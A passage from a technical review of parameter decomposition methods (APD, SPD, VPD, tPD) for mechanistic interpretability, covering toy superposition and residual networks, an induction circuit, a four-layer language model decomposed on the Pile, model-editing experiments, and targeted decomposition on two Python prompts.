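The matrix $W$ maps the features into fewer dimensions, $W^\top$ expands them again, and $b$ is a list of constants. The network is trained to return its input. Braun and colleagues used two versions, one with 5 features and 2 hidden dimensions and one with 40 features and 10 hidden dimensions. Each feature is zero with probability 0.95, independently of the others, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

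If $W_c$ is column $c$ of $W$, then $W=\sum_c W_ce_c^\top$. The piece $W_ce_c^\top$ multiplies only feature $c$, so it contributes nothing when that feature is absent. The expansion by $W^\top$ leaks a little of the present features into the absent ones, but the constants and the ReLU should remove most of it. Braun and colleagues therefore treat the columns as the network's true mechanisms. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix, could not recover them because it returns at most as many pieces as the rank of $W$, which is 2 in the smaller network.

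To make the comparison, researchers take each column of $W$ and find the component whose corresponding column points in the most similar direction. They then record the cosine between the two columns and the ratio of their lengths, both of which are 1 for a perfect match.

| Network | APD cosine | APD length ratio | SPD cosine | SPD length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
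| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

APD found the right directions, but its components were 7% to 11% too short. Braun and colleagues suspect that the penalty on complicated components shrank them. SPD has no such penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues report that SPD also needed less tuning and gave the same result from different random starting points. In the smaller network, they gave SPD 20 subcomponents. Five each represented one column, and the other 15 stayed close to zero.

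Bushnaq and colleagues then made the task harder by inserting an identity matrix between the squeezing and expanding steps. APD failed on this network, but SPD still recovered the columns of $W$ and split the inserted matrix into as many pieces as its rank (2 or 10). The network should need almost all of these pieces on every input. This split agrees with the hand-worked matrix, since five features reach the inserted 2×2 identity along five different lines, too many for each to have its own piece.

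### More functions than neurons

Braun and colleagues designed their second task to test whether APD can separate computations that share neurons. Each of the 100 input features is nonzero with probability 0.01, and nonzero values are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. A fixed random matrix $W_E$ embeds the features in 1,000 dimensions. A matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ maps the embedding to 50 ReLU neurons, and $W_{\text{out}}$ maps their activations back to 1,000 dimensions, where the network adds them to the original embedding. The transpose of $W_E$ then maps the sum to the outputs. The target for each feature is $y_i=x_i+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$, so the network has to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. Braun and colleagues expected one mechanism per feature, each spread over several neurons.

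APD found a component for every feature, and each used roughly the same neurons as the original network did for that feature. Braun and colleagues then removed half of the components at random. The output barely changed when they kept the components for the features in the input, but the error was large when they removed those too. However, some components also did part of the computation for a second feature.

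This mixing comes partly from a setting that depends on the data. The user must set how many components APD keeps per input on average, and the natural choice is the expected number of active features, $100\times0.01=1$. More components fully served two features at that value than at 1.28, because many batches contained more active features than the number of components APD could keep. At 1.28, however, APD split the computation for some features among several components. Restricting each component to rank one in each layer largely solved both problems.

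Unlike APD, SPD does not require choosing how many components to keep. On the same kind of network and the same input distribution, SPD split $W_{\text{in}}$ into 100 subcomponents, one per feature, but left $W_{\text{out}}$ as a single component of rank 50. APD had split $W_{\text{out}}$ into about 100 pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues believe APD's split was wrong because the number of components to keep was badly chosen. They acknowledge that they did not know beforehand which answer to expect for $W_{\text{out}}$.

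Counting dimensions supports SPD's answer. A piece of $W_{\text{out}}$ that served only one feature would need a read direction orthogonal to the neuron activations produced by the other 99. Those activations lie in a 50-dimensional space, and if they span it, only the zero vector is orthogonal to all of them. No later nonlinearity can discard an unwanted output. $W_{\text{in}}$ reads from 1,000 dimensions, in which the 100 embedded features are linearly independent, so each feature can have a read direction orthogonal to all the others.

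SPD's decomposition still depends on the importance coefficient. If it is too low, several subcomponents of $W_{\text{in}}$ respond to the same feature. If it is too high, $W_{\text{out}}$ breaks into roughly 100 pieces, about one per feature, and the reconstruction gets worse. The later VPD paper traced this apparent splitting to negative masks, although it looks as if the data's division into features had been imposed on a matrix that doesn't have it. To keep the importance predictor trainable, SPD lets its outputs, and with them the masks, fall below zero. A mask drawn between 0 and 1 averages a half. As the lower limit moves towards −1, the average moves towards zero, so unneeded pieces can cancel out on average, which may be why the split was penalized so little.

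Both methods also worked on versions with the neurons split across successive layers. With 25 neurons in each of two layers, APD found components that spanned both layers, although more of them served two features than in the one-layer network. SPD recovered 100 mechanisms in the two-layer network and 102 in a three-layer network with 102 features and 17 neurons per layer. It had 400 and 500 subcomponents per matrix, respectively, so it could have found more, whereas in the one-layer network it had exactly 100. The results for the deeper networks varied with the random starting point.

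### Whether the neurons really share the work

It later turned out that the residual network probably doesn't compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. Bhagat, Molas Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced its good performance to the random embedding. The embedded features are not exactly at right angles, so reading them back out returns each feature plus a small mixture of the others. The neurons have to correct for this mixture as well as compute the ReLUs. Training them is equivalent to training a network without the embedding on

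$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+Mx,\qquad M=I-W_EW_E^\top .$$

A network that computes 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignores the others has an error of about 0.083 per feature, after adjusting for how rarely features appear. The trained network reaches about 0.06. Bhagat and colleagues found that this advantage grows with the size of $M$, up to a point, and disappears when $M$ is zero. When they trained a network with the mixture and then continued training without it, the error immediately rose to at least 0.083.

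They also trained networks at different feature probabilities and tested each network across a range of probabilities. Networks trained at probabilities up to about 0.05 treated all features roughly alike. Those trained above about 0.2 gave about half the features a neuron each and hardly responded to the rest. The input distribution therefore shapes the weights before any decomposition begins. Testing how a decomposition depends on its data would require keeping the trained network fixed and changing only the inputs used to fit the decomposition.

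*Compressed Computation under L4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* describes a network that does seem to share its neurons in the intended way. The network has no residual connection, which removes $M$, and it is trained on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. This penalizes large errors much more heavily, so ignoring half the features is no longer a good strategy. In the trained network, each feature activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and every neuron belongs to several sets. When the researchers moved one feature's activation values onto another feature's neurons, the output usually switched to the second feature. They plan to test APD and SPD on this network, whose mechanism they now largely understand.

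$W_{\text{in}}$ can be split into 100 pieces whatever the neurons do with the features. The dispute therefore doesn't invalidate the split, but the split was also never good evidence that the network computes 100 functions.

### A two-step copying circuit

In a toy language task, the decomposition is expected to recover a sequence of steps instead of a list of features. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, trained an attention-only transformer with two layers and one head per layer. Each input has 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 128. A marker token appears once at a random position and again at the end, and the other 62 tokens are random. The network has to predict the token that followed the first marker.

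An attention head's query and key matrices ($Q$ and $K$) determine which position it attends to, and its value matrix ($V$) determines what it copies from that position. Solving the task takes a two-step mechanism called an induction circuit. In the first layer, the token after the marker attends to the previous position and stores the information that it follows the marker. In the second layer, the final marker attends to the token that stored this information and copies its identity.

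Christensen and Smith fitted SPD on the same task, counting errors only at the final position, as in training. They changed the importance predictor to let it look at other positions, because a token's importance here depends on what comes before it. SPD could use up to 100 subcomponents per matrix, but used only one in each of the two query and two key matrices and in the first value matrix. These were active mostly at the expected positions. The second value matrix used 11, of which about five were active at the token to be copied. Christensen and Smith think it needs more because it has to distinguish 128 possible tokens. The network is only 16 dimensions wide, so, as with $W_{\text{out}}$, it can't have a read direction for each token that ignores all the others.

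The decomposed network reproduced the original's predictions almost exactly, and SPD used fewer pieces than a method that prunes the singular value decomposition step by step. Christensen and Smith confirmed the first step directly by withholding position information from the query of the token after the marker, which reduced that token's attention to the marker from 1.0 to 0.094.

The attention patterns match less well. They diverge between the original and decomposed networks by 0.002 in the second layer but by 0.385 in the first. Only the prediction at the final position counts, so the first head's attention from positions that don't affect that prediction can vary freely, which may explain the larger divergence in the first layer.

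Every sequence in the data requires the same circuit, so the experiment doesn't test whether SPD can separate this circuit from others. The data also say little about the rest of the weights. The subcomponents sum to the full matrices, but most of them are never needed on these sequences. As with distribution C, where only $e_1$ occurred, parts of the split can change without affecting any output in the data. (The same paper applies SPD to GPT-2-small, a real language model, using only two sentences.)

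### Are the answers already in the inputs?

In the superposition and residual experiments, the experimenter generates inputs from separate features and counts the method as successful if it finds one component per feature. The features are also easy to separate because any two rarely occur together. In the 5-feature network, only 2.3% of inputs contain more than one feature. In the 40-feature network, about 60% do, but any particular pair appears in only one input in 400.

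The worry is more serious for a matrix that takes the features directly as input. If $W$ in the superposition network were random instead of trained, the piece $W_ce_c^\top$ would still contribute nothing whenever feature $c$ was absent, and the columns would still be the sparsest way to split the first multiplication. The division into columns comes from the data, and the weights only determine the numbers in each column. The same is true of $W_{\text{in}}$ in the residual network, and roughly true of the later layers, because the residual connection passes the embedded features on to them. SPD should therefore find one piece per feature in these matrices even in an untrained network, and running it on one would be a useful control.

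Knowing the correct decomposition also affects how researchers choose settings. Apollo Research, which developed APD, wrote that APD's results took a lot of tuning. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend choosing settings that recover any mechanisms already known. This is sensible for decomposing the unknown parts of a model, but recovering the known parts is then weaker evidence that the method works.

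Part of this objection has a good answer, because the method receives only the network and its inputs, not a list of features. It has to find five overlapping directions in a matrix of rank 2, or 100 random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and assign the right weights to each. APD's short components and mixed features show that a method can do this imperfectly even when the data make the division plain. The answer is less convincing for mechanisms that cross layers. SPD finds pieces within single matrices, and the researchers knew which pieces belonged together in these experiments because they could switch on one feature at a time.

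The better evidence that SPD does not just copy the structure of its inputs into the weights comes from two matrices it kept whole, $W_{\text{out}}$ and the inserted identity. The data consisted of separate features in both cases, so a method that copied that structure would have split the matrices by feature.

Another way to avoid the problem is to write the network by hand, so that its mechanisms are known. Braun and colleagues did this with a two-layer network that computes four wave-shaped functions of a number between 0 and 5, using ten separate neurons for each. The input also includes four switches, each on with probability 0.05, that determine which functions are added together. APD recovered the four groups of weights approximately, but it put some weights in the wrong component and added others that the network didn't have. Braun and colleagues describe the result as cherry-picked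 from many runs. Even here, the input has one switch per function, so the data are divided in the same way as the network.

### What changing the inputs should do

The APD, SPD and induction results each cover a single input distribution per network, so they don't show what happens when features become more common or start to occur together. The counting argument from the hand-worked matrix gives some predictions for a fixed, trained network.

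Take the 5-feature superposition network and let $p$ be the probability of each feature. Splitting $W$ into its five columns uses $5p$ pieces per input on average. The alternative is to split it into two pieces, as many as its rank. Both are needed on most inputs that aren't zero, but each can ignore one feature, so the average is

$$2\big(1-(1-p)^5\big)-2p(1-p)^4 .$$

At the original $p=0.05$, the columns use an average of 0.25 active components per input, compared with 0.37 for the two-piece split. Above about $p=0.31$, the two-piece split uses fewer. In the 40-feature network, the corresponding ten-piece split uses fewer than the columns above about $p=0.25$. SPD should therefore stop finding individual features near these values of $p$, even though the weights are the same. The estimates assume exact reconstruction and count only the first multiplication by $W$, so the actual thresholds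 could be quite different.

The effect of making two features occur together should depend on whether their values vary independently. Suppose the features appear equally often, and each occurs with the other in a share $c$ of its appearances. If their values vary independently, the two columns remain the best split for any $c$ below 1, because some inputs still contain one feature alone. At $c=1$, SPD no longer favors the columns over other ways of splitting the same rank-two matrix. If the features always have equal values when they occur together, the joint inputs lie on a single line. Once $c$ exceeds one half, these inputs are more common than those containing either feature alone, and the columns should no longer be the best split. The best pair then has one piece for the joint input and one for one of the two features, like the oblique pairs in the 2×2 example.

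APD should behave differently because its components can have any rank. In the idealized version of its loss, naming an active component costs $\log_2 C$ bits, where $C$ is the number of components, and each rank it contains costs another $\alpha$ bits. Keeping the two features separate costs $2p(\log_2C+\alpha)$ per input. A merged component is active with probability $p(2-c)$ and costs $\log_2C+2\alpha$ each time. Merging is cheaper when

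$$c>\frac{2\alpha}{\log_2C+2\alpha}.$$

With 50 components and $\alpha=8$, the threshold is about 0.74, far above the 0.05 that independent features give in the superposition experiments. APD should therefore merge two features that occur together 80% of the time, while SPD should keep them apart on the same inputs if their values vary independently.

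## A language model decomposed on its pretraining data

Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD to decompose a language model on the Pile, a large public collection of mostly English text that includes scientific papers, computer code and web pages. They had trained the model on the same data, leaving out copyrighted material, so the model and its decomposition share an input distribution, as in the toy experiments. Unlike the toy networks, the language model has no expected decomposition, and nobody designed its inputs so that each contains a few separate features.

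### The model and the fit

The model is a transformer with four layers and 67 million weights. It trained for 100,000 steps on batches of 1,024 passages, each 512 tokens long, or about 52 billion tokens in total. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the 28 million weights outside the embedding, which is the table that converts tokens to vectors and back. These weights form 24 matrices, six per layer: the query, key, value and output matrices of the attention heads, and the two matrices that lead into and out of the layer's neurons.

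VPD had 38,912 subcomponents available, 9,728 per layer. The fit ran for 400,000 steps on batches of 64 passages, for a total of about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train the model.

The causal importance network is much bigger than the model being decomposed. It has eight layers of width 2,048, while the model has four of width 768, and the network's dimensions imply about 540 million weights. A network this large can learn in detail when each subcomponent matters on Pile text, but it also has ample capacity to learn patterns that hold only on that text.

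At the end of the fit, 9,972 subcomponents were alive. An average of 205 of them (2.1%) had nonzero importance at any one position in the text, or between eight and nine per matrix.

| Layer | Alive subcomponents | Mean number in use per position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 9,972 | 205.0 |

Many subcomponents have recognizable roles. In the attention matrices of layer 1, for example, one key subcomponent responds to the word "it", one value subcomponent to conjunctions such as "and" and "but", and one output subcomponent to titles and introductions, particularly those of scientific papers. A query subcomponent and a key subcomponent together direct attention to recent tokens, and they are important at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions, respectively.

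Some of these roles depend on the data more than others. The model would probably use the pair for recent tokens on almost any text, but it can use the subcomponent for titles only on documents that have titles. Passage length matters too. Three key subcomponents in layer 1 are important almost only on the first few tokens of a passage. The first four tokens make up 0.8% of a 512-token passage and 10% of a 40-token prompt, so fitting on short prompts would make these subcomponents look much more common.

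### How closely the subcomponents reproduce the model

Bushnaq and colleagues measured the quality of the decomposition by cross-entropy, the average negative log probability that a model assigns to the correct next token. Lower scores are better, and the original model scores 2.71 on held-out Pile text. They ran the model without the remainder component, using different masks on the subcomponents. For each score, they worked out how much of its training compute the original model had used when it reached that score.

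| Masks | Cross-entropy | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents kept | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random permitted masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only importances above 0 kept | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only importances above 0.1 kept | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Importances themselves as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only importances above 0.5 kept | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Dropping the subcomponents with importances between 0 and 0.1 raises the cross-entropy by only 0.01, so these subcomponents have little effect on the output, although they still count towards the 205 in use per position.

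When run with only the subcomponents it supposedly needs, the model predicts Pile text about as well as it did after an eighth of its training. Language models tend to learn common patterns before rare ones, so some of the lost performance may come from mechanisms the model seldom uses. An average over the whole Pile can't show whether it does.

The decomposition does much worse under adversarial masking. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the single set of ablations that would do the most damage across 128 held-out passages, changing only subcomponents that the causal importance network had marked as partly or wholly unneeded. The divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so by 160 steps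 the ablated model is much worse than uniform guessing.

The decomposition may still be useful. As with the idle circuits that each add a little noise, Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness. They suggest judging a decomposition by the ablations people would realistically perform and the data on which they would use the ablated model, so how much robustness is enough also depends on a choice of data. But they think decompositions can be made much more robust, and they don't know whether the current level is enough for combining explanations of single inputs into an explanation of the whole model.

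If a decomposition fitted on narrower data breaks under a long adversarial search on unfamiliar text, the unfamiliarity isn't necessarily the cause. The Pile decomposition breaks under such a search even on text from its own distribution.

### What "alive" counts

The 9,972 alive subcomponents are those whose mean importance on the Pile is above $10^{-6}$, so the same decomposition would have a different number alive on German news or Python code.

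Bushnaq and colleagues also report a lower count, from a test of whether VPD finds more subcomponents when it has more available. They counted the subcomponents that "activate at least once every 1M tokens" and found between 6,500 and 7,000 in each of four runs. One of those runs was the main decomposition, for which the other count was 9,972.

The two counts differ by about 3,000, although their definitions sound almost equivalent. Importance is never greater than 1, so a subcomponent with a mean above $10^{-6}$ must have nonzero importance at more than one position in a million. If any nonzero importance counted as activating, the second count would be at least as high as the first on the same text. Bushnaq and colleagues do not specify how large an importance must be to count as activating, so the difference remains unexplained.

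Elsewhere they use a threshold of 0.1 to collect example texts for a subcomponent and a default of 0.01 to group subcomponents. They prefer to use mean importance to decide which subcomponents are alive, because there are often very small, meaningless importances that make it hard to choose a cutoff for counting activations. The toy networks had the same problem. According to the *SPD paper report*, a published log of those experiments, many importances in the three-layer residual network are slightly above zero even though the subcomponents have little influence. Later versions of the code therefore use a higher threshold for these counts, such as 0.1.

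Alive counts from different datasets are therefore comparable only if they use the same threshold and definition. Otherwise, a researcher who refitted this model on other text and found 7,000 alive subcomponents could conclude that 3,000 had disappeared when only the counting rule had changed.

### Mechanisms that the Pile rarely uses

VPD's losses don't discourage giving a separate subcomponent to a mechanism that the model uses at only one position in ten million. At the final settings, marking a subcomponent as fully important at one of a batch's 32,768 positions adds 0.0003 to the loss at that position, compared with 0.0017 at each position for a subcomponent the model needs everywhere. A separate subcomponent for the rare mechanism is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the divergence by more than 0.0003 where the model uses it.

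The mechanism is hard to learn because it would appear in only about one batch in 300, or roughly 1,300 times during the whole fit. If the model used it at one position in a billion, it would appear only about 13 times, which seems far too few to learn two vectors with at least 768 entries each and when they matter.

If VPD isolates the mechanism in its own subcomponent, that subcomponent has a mean importance of at most $10^{-7}$ and doesn't count as alive. VPD might instead combine the mechanism with a more common one, in a subcomponent that would seem to have one clear role and a few odd exceptions. Or it might never isolate the mechanism, leaving its weights spread over the remainder and various subcomponents that count as unneeded on the relevant inputs. Ablating the remainder and those subcomponents would destroy the behavior, but at too few positions to affect the mean cross-entropy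 noticeably. In all three cases, the published averages would look the same as for a model without the mechanism.

Bushnaq and colleagues rank subcomponents by mean importance and report that it typically drops sharply between the alive and the dead ones. This is a little surprising, because word frequencies in natural text fall off gradually, and if the frequencies of a model's mechanisms did too, a method that found all of them should produce a gradual decline. Perhaps a model this small has few rare mechanisms, or perhaps VPD doesn't find them. To distinguish between these explanations, one could decompose the same model again on data with many more examples of some rare kind of text and look for subcomponents that the original decomposition lacks.

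The labels are similarly limited, because they mainly describe what the model does often on the Pile. A language model wrote short descriptions of the 10,000 most frequently active subcomponents, using up to 30 examples of each. Bushnaq and colleagues left out the rest because they activate too rarely to label reliably. For instance, Bushnaq and colleagues find it remarkable how many subcomponents help predict closing brackets and similar symbols, and suggest that this may be one of the few tasks simple enough for the model to do well. Another reason could be that the Pile contains a lot of code and mathematical notation, where brackets are common.

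### More subcomponents and different starting points

In the capacity test, Bushnaq and colleagues fitted VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents, a range of about 19,500 to 156,000. The number of alive subcomponents stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and reconstruction quality and the number of subcomponents in use per position also stayed roughly constant.

They ran the same test on transcoders, auxiliary networks that imitate a model's layers using many more units, of which only a few are active at once. The number of active transcoder units grew almost in proportion to the number available. This known problem is called feature splitting, in which a larger set of units replaces one general unit with several specialized ones. VPD should avoid feature splitting for the same reason it rules out a lookup table of the dataset.

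The test gives good evidence that the number of subcomponents available doesn't determine how many VPD uses, but it doesn't show that the four runs find the same ones. Bushnaq and colleagues compared write directions between runs, counting a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. Only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest run had more than one match in the largest, compared with 57% for transcoders with dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 units. But a low rate of multiple matches is less impressive if many subcomponents have no match at all, as the comparison between random starting points suggests.

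For that comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the main decomposition from five random starting points. For each vector in one run, they found the vector in another run with the highest cosine similarity, then averaged these similarities.

| Matched objects | After fitting | Before fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Write vectors | 0.481 | 0.126 |
| Read vectors | 0.516 | 0.130 |
| Whole subcomponents | 0.283 | 0.012 |
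| Grouped components | 0.318 | not given |

The similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their read and write vectors. Similarities of about 0.5 for each vector therefore give only about 0.25 for the matrices, close to the 0.283 for whole subcomponents.

The similarities are clearly higher after fitting than before, so the model and the data do constrain the result. But two runs on the same data still disagree a great deal. Part of the disagreement could come from mechanisms of rank two or more being split arbitrarily. Grouping the pieces raises the similarity only from 0.283 to 0.318, which suggests that splitting is not the main cause. However, Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune the grouping method carefully, so the groups themselves may be poor.

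Some of the disagreement between seeds may also be harmless, because plain cosine similarity includes directions that rarely appear in the model's activations on the Pile. Weighting the comparison by those activations would show how much of the disagreement affects what the subcomponents do on the Pile.

The transcoder results suggest that the fitting objective matters. Transcoders trained to reproduce each layer's activations have similarities of 0.81 when each one reproduces a single layer and 0.61 when their units write to several layers. When transcoders are trained on the model's final output, as VPD is, the similarities fall to 0.44 and 0.35. Training only on the output seems to leave a method a lot of freedom in how it arranges its internal parts.

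Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give to consistency between runs. A network may have a range of equally faithful decompositions instead of one correct set of mechanisms. In that case, choosing the input data would narrow the range without selecting a single decomposition.

If someone decomposed the model on code and found an average similarity of 0.28 to the Pile subcomponents, that would be no evidence that the data had changed them, because a second decomposition on the Pile gives the same figure. A proper test would use several starting points on each dataset and check whether runs on different datasets are less alike than runs on the same one. It would also need to measure how much the similarity varies between pairs of runs, because the published figures are averages over runs.

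### A smaller model fitted on stories

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained a two-layer model with the same architecture on SimpleStories, a collection of short, simply written stories, and decomposed it. They found that its components, and their diagrams of how the components interact, were cleaner than those for the Pile model, but noted that SimpleStories is much narrower than the Pile. As with the Pile model, adding subcomponents did not increase the number that VPD used.

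The two decompositions differ in both model and data, so narrow data may not explain the cleaner components. The SimpleStories model has half as many layers and was trained only on stories, so it probably contains fewer mechanisms and less overlap between them. Its decomposition might have been cleaner whatever inputs Bushnaq and colleagues had used to fit it.

To separate the two explanations, one could run VPD on the Pile model using SimpleStories text. This would keep the larger model's weights and change only the data used for the decomposition. If the components still came out cleaner, the narrow data would be responsible. The result might be misleading, though, because the Pile model's weights also contain whatever it uses for code and scientific papers, and stories would hardly constrain how VPD splits those.

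The reverse experiment, decomposing the SimpleStories model on the Pile, would be harder to interpret. That model never learned to process most of the Pile, so its outputs on that text may be close to arbitrary, but VPD would still optimize for reproducing them with as few subcomponents as possible.

### Editing the model

Changing what a subcomponent writes is a different kind of test from ablating it, because the fitting procedure does not optimize for such changes.

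Bushnaq and colleagues tried this with emoticons such as ":)". They found six subcomponents in one layer 2 matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon and hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They kept one subcomponent's read direction and replaced its write direction with one that strongly raises the probability of the letter "o". The edited model should turn every emoticon into a surprised face, ":o", and otherwise behave as before.

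They measured side effects in two ways, by how much the model's predictions changed on the 20 tokens either side of each place where the subcomponent is important, and by how much they changed across the dataset wherever it isn't. For comparison, they used low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), which trains a small addition to the same weight matrix.

Compared with the edit, fine-tuning on 10 examples had fewer side effects on the surrounding tokens, which were in the fine-tuning data, but more on the dataset as a whole. Fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects on both. The edit therefore had an advantage only when examples were scarce and the effects on other text mattered. Its read direction came from a fit on billions of Pile tokens, while the 10-example fine-tuning used only ten short passages.

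Bushnaq and colleagues chose emoticons because a few subcomponents seemed to handle nothing else, so they call the example cherry-picked. They also used the chosen subcomponent to decide what counts as an emoticon, both in the fine-tuning examples and when they measured how often the edited model predicted "o". The results therefore don't show what happens on emoticons for which the model relies only on the other five subcomponents. They note that this was the first interpretable method they tried, so a more elaborate edit might do better.

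### Removing German

The German fine-tuning experiment mentioned earlier, an exploratory hackathon project from 2026, used the same model and decomposition. The aim was to make the model's predictions of German text no better than chance while leaving English intact. The researcher first adjusted the scale factors of 16 subcomponents. Most were labeled as relating to foreign languages in general, so he then trained only one number, the scale factor of the subcomponent labeled as specific to German, in the layer 3 value matrix.

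This took about four tokens of German text and raised the cross-entropy on English by less than 0.1. Low-rank fine-tuning needed 32 tokens to meet the same standard. The researcher acknowledges that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because making the decomposition and the labels had already taken a lot of German text.

The effects on other languages are more informative, partly because the training objective mistakenly protected only English rather than every language except German. Low-rank fine-tuning usually damaged French, Spanish and Italian badly, even when the researcher confined it to the same matrix as the German subcomponent. The more successful version of the single-number edit, which reversed the subcomponent's sign, left French and Spanish almost unchanged but still damaged Italian. Closer inspection suggested that the subcomponent was not purely German.

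The subcomponent's read and write directions thus carried useful information about French and Spanish that came from the decomposition data and was missing from the fine-tuning objective. If the Pile had contained German but no French or Spanish, nothing in the fit would have kept the subcomponent from affecting those two languages. The damage to Italian also shows that relying on a label is risky, because a label summarizes a limited number of examples.

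### Text unlike the Pile

Neither edit tests the decomposition on text very different from the data it was fitted to. The emoticon experiment used only Pile text. The German experiment used European Parliament proceedings, and the full Pile includes a collection of the same proceedings, so this kind of text probably wasn't new to the model or the decomposition.

The German experiment also provides little evidence about the causal importance network. The edit applies one fixed scale factor at every position, so the network does not have to predict where the subcomponent matters. An edit could work well on new text even if the predicted importances there were poor.

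Bushnaq and colleagues tested what happens when the activations inside the model change while the text stays the same. They replaced the neurons of all four layers with a decomposed version, giving each replacement either the original activations or activations that contained errors from earlier replacements. Transcoders trained on original activations raised cross-entropy by as little as 0.18 when given the original activations, but by 2.9 to 3.5 when errors carried over. VPD raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 in both conditions, and also when they replaced one layer at a time. They attribute VPD's consistency to the wide variety of ablations in its training and to its subcomponents being parts of the original weights. The result is encouraging evidence that the subcomponents tolerate somewhat unfamiliar activations, but reconstruction errors on Pile text are a much milder change than a new kind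 of text.

No one appears to have published a test of the causal importance network on text unlike the Pile. One could run it on such text, keep only the subcomponents with nonzero predicted importance, and compare the rise in cross-entropy with the 0.23 on the Pile. If the rise were much larger, the cause could be either the subcomponents or the predictions. Estimating the importances again on the new text, with the subcomponents fixed, would help show which. Bushnaq and colleagues already do something similar for single prompts.

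## Decomposing only what a model uses on a chosen set of inputs

Vigouroux and Sharkey used tPD, the targeted method, to decompose the same four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed on the Pile, but they looked only for the subcomponents that the model uses on a chosen set of inputs. The inputs were two short lines of Python in one experiment and documents in CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, in another. Because only the data change, these experiments are the most direct evidence so far of how narrow data affect the components.

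### Two streams of data

The researcher supplies the *target data*, the inputs to explain. The *non-target data* are sampled from the model's original training distribution, which was the Pile for the language models. Each training step runs one target batch and one non-target batch of equal size, and adds their gradients before updating.

As in VPD, every weight matrix in tPD has a component $\Delta=W-\sum_c u_cv_c^\top$. VPD keeps $\Delta$ small and treats it as unnecessary on all inputs. In tPD, $\Delta$ is a *catch-all component* that can have any rank and size and is unnecessary only on the target data.

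| | Target data | Non-target data |
|---|---|---|
| Catch-all component | Ablated by any amount, chosen to do the most damage | Always fully present |
| Subcomponents | Adversarial and random masks | Random masks only |
| Importance loss | Normal coefficient | Doubled coefficient |

On target data, the subcomponents have to reproduce the model's output on their own, because the adversary can remove the catch-all component entirely. On non-target data the mask of $\Delta$ is 1, so the masked matrix simplifies to

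$$W'=W-\sum_c(1-m_c)\,u_cv_c^\top .$$

This is the original matrix with some subcomponents partly subtracted. The non-target batches therefore test whether removing a subcomponent from the intact model changes its output on ordinary text.

The importance loss counts subcomponents on both kinds of data but excludes the catch-all component $\Delta$. Mechanisms that the model uses only outside the target data therefore end up in $\Delta$, where they add nothing to this loss. A subcomponent needed on the target data adds to the loss at every non-target position where it is also needed. This pushes its read direction away from activations that are common in other text. Vigouroux and Sharkey doubled the coefficient on non-target batches because fewer subcomponents are active there.

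Their training losses include neither VPD's frequency loss nor its penalty on the size of $\Delta$. The adversary also starts late. In the four-layer Python experiment, it was used only in the last fifth of the 30,000 training steps, after training with random masks.

### Toy models

Vigouroux and Sharkey first tried tPD on the residual network with 100 features and 50 neurons, choosing features 5, 10 and 15 as the target. A full decomposition of the input matrix finds one subcomponent per feature, and tPD found exactly the three for the target features. The causal importance network also correctly left them inactive on other features. The full decomposition needs at least 100 subcomponent slots per matrix and took about 2,500 steps to converge, while tPD worked with as few as five slots and took about 500 steps.

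The more informative toy example is a network that squeezes five features into two dimensions, passes them through a 2×2 identity matrix and expands them again. Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed it with feature 2 as the only target, using tPD and, separately, ordinary SPD fitted on feature 2 alone. Ordinary SPD got the weights for feature 2 right but gave the weights for the other four features arbitrary values, because those features were never active during fitting. It also left many unused subcomponents with nonzero weights for those four features.

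tPD found one subcomponent in each matrix. In the squeezing and expanding matrices, it resembled the full decomposition's subcomponent for feature 2. In the identity matrix, it only mapped feature 2's hidden vector to itself, which is one part of a rank-two mechanism. With features 1, 2 and 3 as the target, tPD recovered the whole identity matrix.

The slice also depends on the non-target data. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* (2025), an introduction to SPD, describes the hidden vectors in this network as the corners of a pentagon. Suppose they all have length 1. A subcomponent that maps $h_2$ to itself has the form $h_2r^\top$ with $r^\top h_2=1$, which leaves one free number in $r$. If $r=h_2$, the subcomponent responds to each neighbouring feature with strength 0.31. Tilting $r$ until the response to one neighbour is zero doubles the response to the other, to 0.62. No $r$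 makes the response to all four other features zero, so the best choice depends on how common each of them is in the non-target data.

### Two lines of Python

For the four-layer language model, the target data were two three-token prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model correctly completes with "np" and "pd". The non-target data were 64-token passages from the Pile.

So little target data would hardly constrain a decomposition by itself. The prompts share their first token, and the model reads from left to right, so each matrix receives only five different activation vectors, $x_1$ to $x_5$. If none of them is a linear combination of the others, some vectors $w_1$ to $w_5$ satisfy $w_i^\top x_i=1$ and $w_i^\top x_j=0$ for $j \neq i$. The subcomponents $(Wx_i)\,w_i^\top$ then reproduce the matrix's outputs on these five vectors exactly, with one subcomponent in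 use at each position.

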